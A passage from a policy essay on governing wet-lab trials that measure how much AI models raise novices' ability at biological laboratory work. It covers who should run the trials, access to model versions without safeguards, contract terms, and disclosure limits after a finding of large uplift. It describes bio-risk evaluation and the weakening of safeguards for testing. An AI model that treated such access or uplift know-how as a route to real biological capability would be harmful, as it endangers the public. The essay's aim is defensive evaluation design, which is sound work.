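Regulators could introduce the disclosure and justification duties now, because neither depends on a laboratory that can run trials regularly. A compulsory pooled trial makes sense once such a laboratory exists. Requiring a single developer to run its own trial is easiest to defend when the developer wants to publish the weights of a model stronger than any already tested, because it can't withdraw the weights afterwards.

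### Who could run the trials

Developers could start trials soonest because they can begin before release, control access to versions of their models without safeguards, and know how to get the best from them. But they would be testing products they want to sell. An outside team could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning participants to groups, scoring their work and holding the data until the analysis is complete.

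Another approach is for a nonprofit to run the study with money from industry and charities, as in Active Site's trial. The Frontier Model Forum let several developers contribute to that trial, so none had to organise it alone. But voluntary funders can stop paying after an unwelcome result. They could prevent this by committing money for several trials in advance, and by letting people who don't work for them choose the models and tasks.

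In his essay for METR, Luca Righetti suggests that government AI safety institutes could also run trials. He wants governments to empower these institutes to form more partnerships with companies on national security questions. A public institute could keep a permanent team and consult people with access to classified information about real threats. It would also have less reason than a developer to want a particular result, although a government that wants to attract AI companies isn't entirely neutral.

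The UK AI Security Institute is an obvious candidate to run these trials because it already does laboratory research and tests leading models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised it an extra £120 million, as CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* reported. At the exchange rate in that report, Active Site's trial cost about £1.4 million. Two trials a year at that price would cost less than £3 million, so the institute could probably afford them if it could find the staff.

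Access to models is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the latest frontier models. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the resumption followed work with developers and the US government.

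Such an interruption would damage a wet-lab trial more than a benchmark test. Researchers can rerun a benchmark when access returns, but participants who lose the model in the fourth week of an eight-week trial can't just resume where they stopped. An institute should therefore secure access for the whole trial before it recruits anyone. The October announcement doesn't oblige developers to provide that access. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

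Institutes could also share trials across borders. The British and Canadian institutes will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*. The partnership doesn't commit either country to a joint trial, but a trial with a laboratory in each country could recruit faster than one with a single site. The researchers would need to randomly assign people to the two arms within each site, so that differences between the laboratories weren't mistaken for an effect of AI.

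The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including biological ones. Restrictions on foreign access would affect CAISI less than the British institute, because most of the leading developers are American.

The Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University recommends that CAISI first decide which biological outcomes matter most, then identify the AI capabilities that could lead to them, and then design evaluations. It warns against tests that aren't rigorous enough or that miss the most worrying risks. This order would suit wet-lab trials particularly well because a trial has room for only a few tasks, while a benchmark can cover dozens of topics cheaply. Choosing the wrong tasks would waste most of the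 money spent on a trial. CAISI could design the trial with safe substitute tasks and pay a nonprofit such as Active Site to run it.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain is also setting up an organisation that could eventually host trials. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* describes an independent nonprofit with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, and the government's plan doesn't mention uplift trials.

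The companies' commitments are mostly in kind. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. These contributions could supply the AI arm of a trial, but they can't pay for laboratory space, supervisors or participants. The public money could pay for those if the lab decided to include trials in its work.

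There is a case for adding them. The lab's mission includes understanding and preventing biological threats as well as responding to them, and its planned research will cover risks that advances in AI make possible. A small nonprofit would find it hard to match the lab's resources, which will include biologists and AI specialists in the same organisation and work with the UK Health Security Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

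However, up to two-thirds of its initial backing would come from two companies whose models it would have to test. The lab might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed one of them, or people might suspect it of hesitating. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that develops AI for biology, are partners too. The government also promises a scientific advisory committee, but has not yet announced its members or powers.

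The AI Security Institute would be better placed to design the trial, analyze it and decide whether to publish the results. The new lab could contribute facilities and biological expertise. The institute depends on the same companies for access to models, but unlike the lab, it doesn't depend on them for two-thirds of its resources. Separating the roles would also protect the lab's other work, because a company that disliked a trial result would have less reason to withdraw support for vaccine research.

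### Access without safeguards

An independent team can't measure how much a model could help people if the model keeps refusing to answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on a set of protein-design tasks with OpenAI's filters off, the model still refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the remaining attempts.

For a trial that measures the model itself, the developer should provide a version trained to be helpful without refusals. The EU Code partly covers this for models already on the market. It calls for developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to the versions with the fewest safety measures, but exempts models at least as safe as others already assessed.

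The released product needs its own test. SecureBio couldn't compare GPT-5.5's refusals fairly with those of GPT-5.4 because its earlier results for GPT-5.4 included the safety classifiers. A full assessment would therefore need one AI arm with the unrestricted model and another with the released product. If uplift were large in the first and close to zero in the second, the safeguards would be preventing most of the uplift, and the developer would need to protect them and the model weights accordingly.

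Letting dozens of newly recruited people use an unrestricted model is itself risky. Hong and colleagues let participants use the models only on laptops the study provided, and recorded the conversations. A trial of a stronger model would need tighter controls, such as a connection that works only inside the laboratory and staff who watch for questions unrelated to the tasks. If the model were dangerous enough, the researchers might also need to vet participants. Vetting could make the sample less typical, but that would be better than giving an unknown person help from such a model.

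The contract matters as much as technical access. It should require the developer to keep the model version unchanged throughout the trial and prevent it from ending access because early results look bad. The researchers should be free to publish without the developer's approval, though the developer can have a short period to correct factual errors and point out dangerous details. Payment shouldn't depend on the result, and the researchers should disclose any other work they do for the developer.

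### What to publish after a finding of large uplift

Active Site could publish a detailed account partly because its main result was reassuring. If a trial found that novices with a model were three times as likely to finish as those without one, the same level of detail might be dangerous. A 22-step breakdown of the work would show which obstacles the model removes, and the participants' conversations with it would contain the advice that removed them.

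Keeping the whole result secret would be a mistake. Suppose five trials found gains of 0, 2, 4, 15 and 20 percentage points, and the researchers withheld the two largest. The average published gain would be 2 points, while the average of all five would be just over 8. Regulators and other developers would then base their safeguards on a misleading record. People would also learn to treat silence as bad news, so the secrecy might not work for long.

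Researchers should decide what they will publish before the trial starts, and register that plan alongside the decision margin. They should publish at least the number of people in each arm, how many succeeded, the confidence interval, the participants' background and a general description of the tasks. A regulator can tell from these figures whether uplift is above the margin, and an attacker would get little practical help from them. Researchers should share participants' conversations with the model, the most useful prompts and the results for individual steps only with approved reviewers.

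The UK AI Security Institute said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but gave no figures. Readers would have learned much more from the success rates with and without the model and an uncertainty interval, none of which would have revealed how anyone did the work.

When to publish depends on whether the developer can fix the problem. With a hosted model, the researchers should tell the developer and the relevant government bodies first, then publish once the developer has had time to strengthen the safeguards. The delay needs a limit, or the developer could use it to suppress the result. The EU Code sets a similar limit for outside evaluators of released models. A company's disclosure policy can delay their publication by no more than 30 business days, unless the case is exceptional, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

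If the weights are already public, the developer can't withdraw the model, but a short delay in publishing the trial results could still help others prepare. For example, it could give synthetic DNA companies time to tighten their checks on orders. Naming the model might attract people who want to misuse it, though public rankings already show which open models are strongest. Hiding the name could lead another developer to release a similar model without knowing the danger. Unless the model's strength in biology was previously unknown, the researchers should usually name it and withhold the details of how it helped.

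Regulators should get the full results. SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The same rule would work for trial reports. SecureBio similarly replaces sensitive objectives and tools with general descriptions when it quotes GPT-5.5's answers, so readers can follow the finding without getting the advice.
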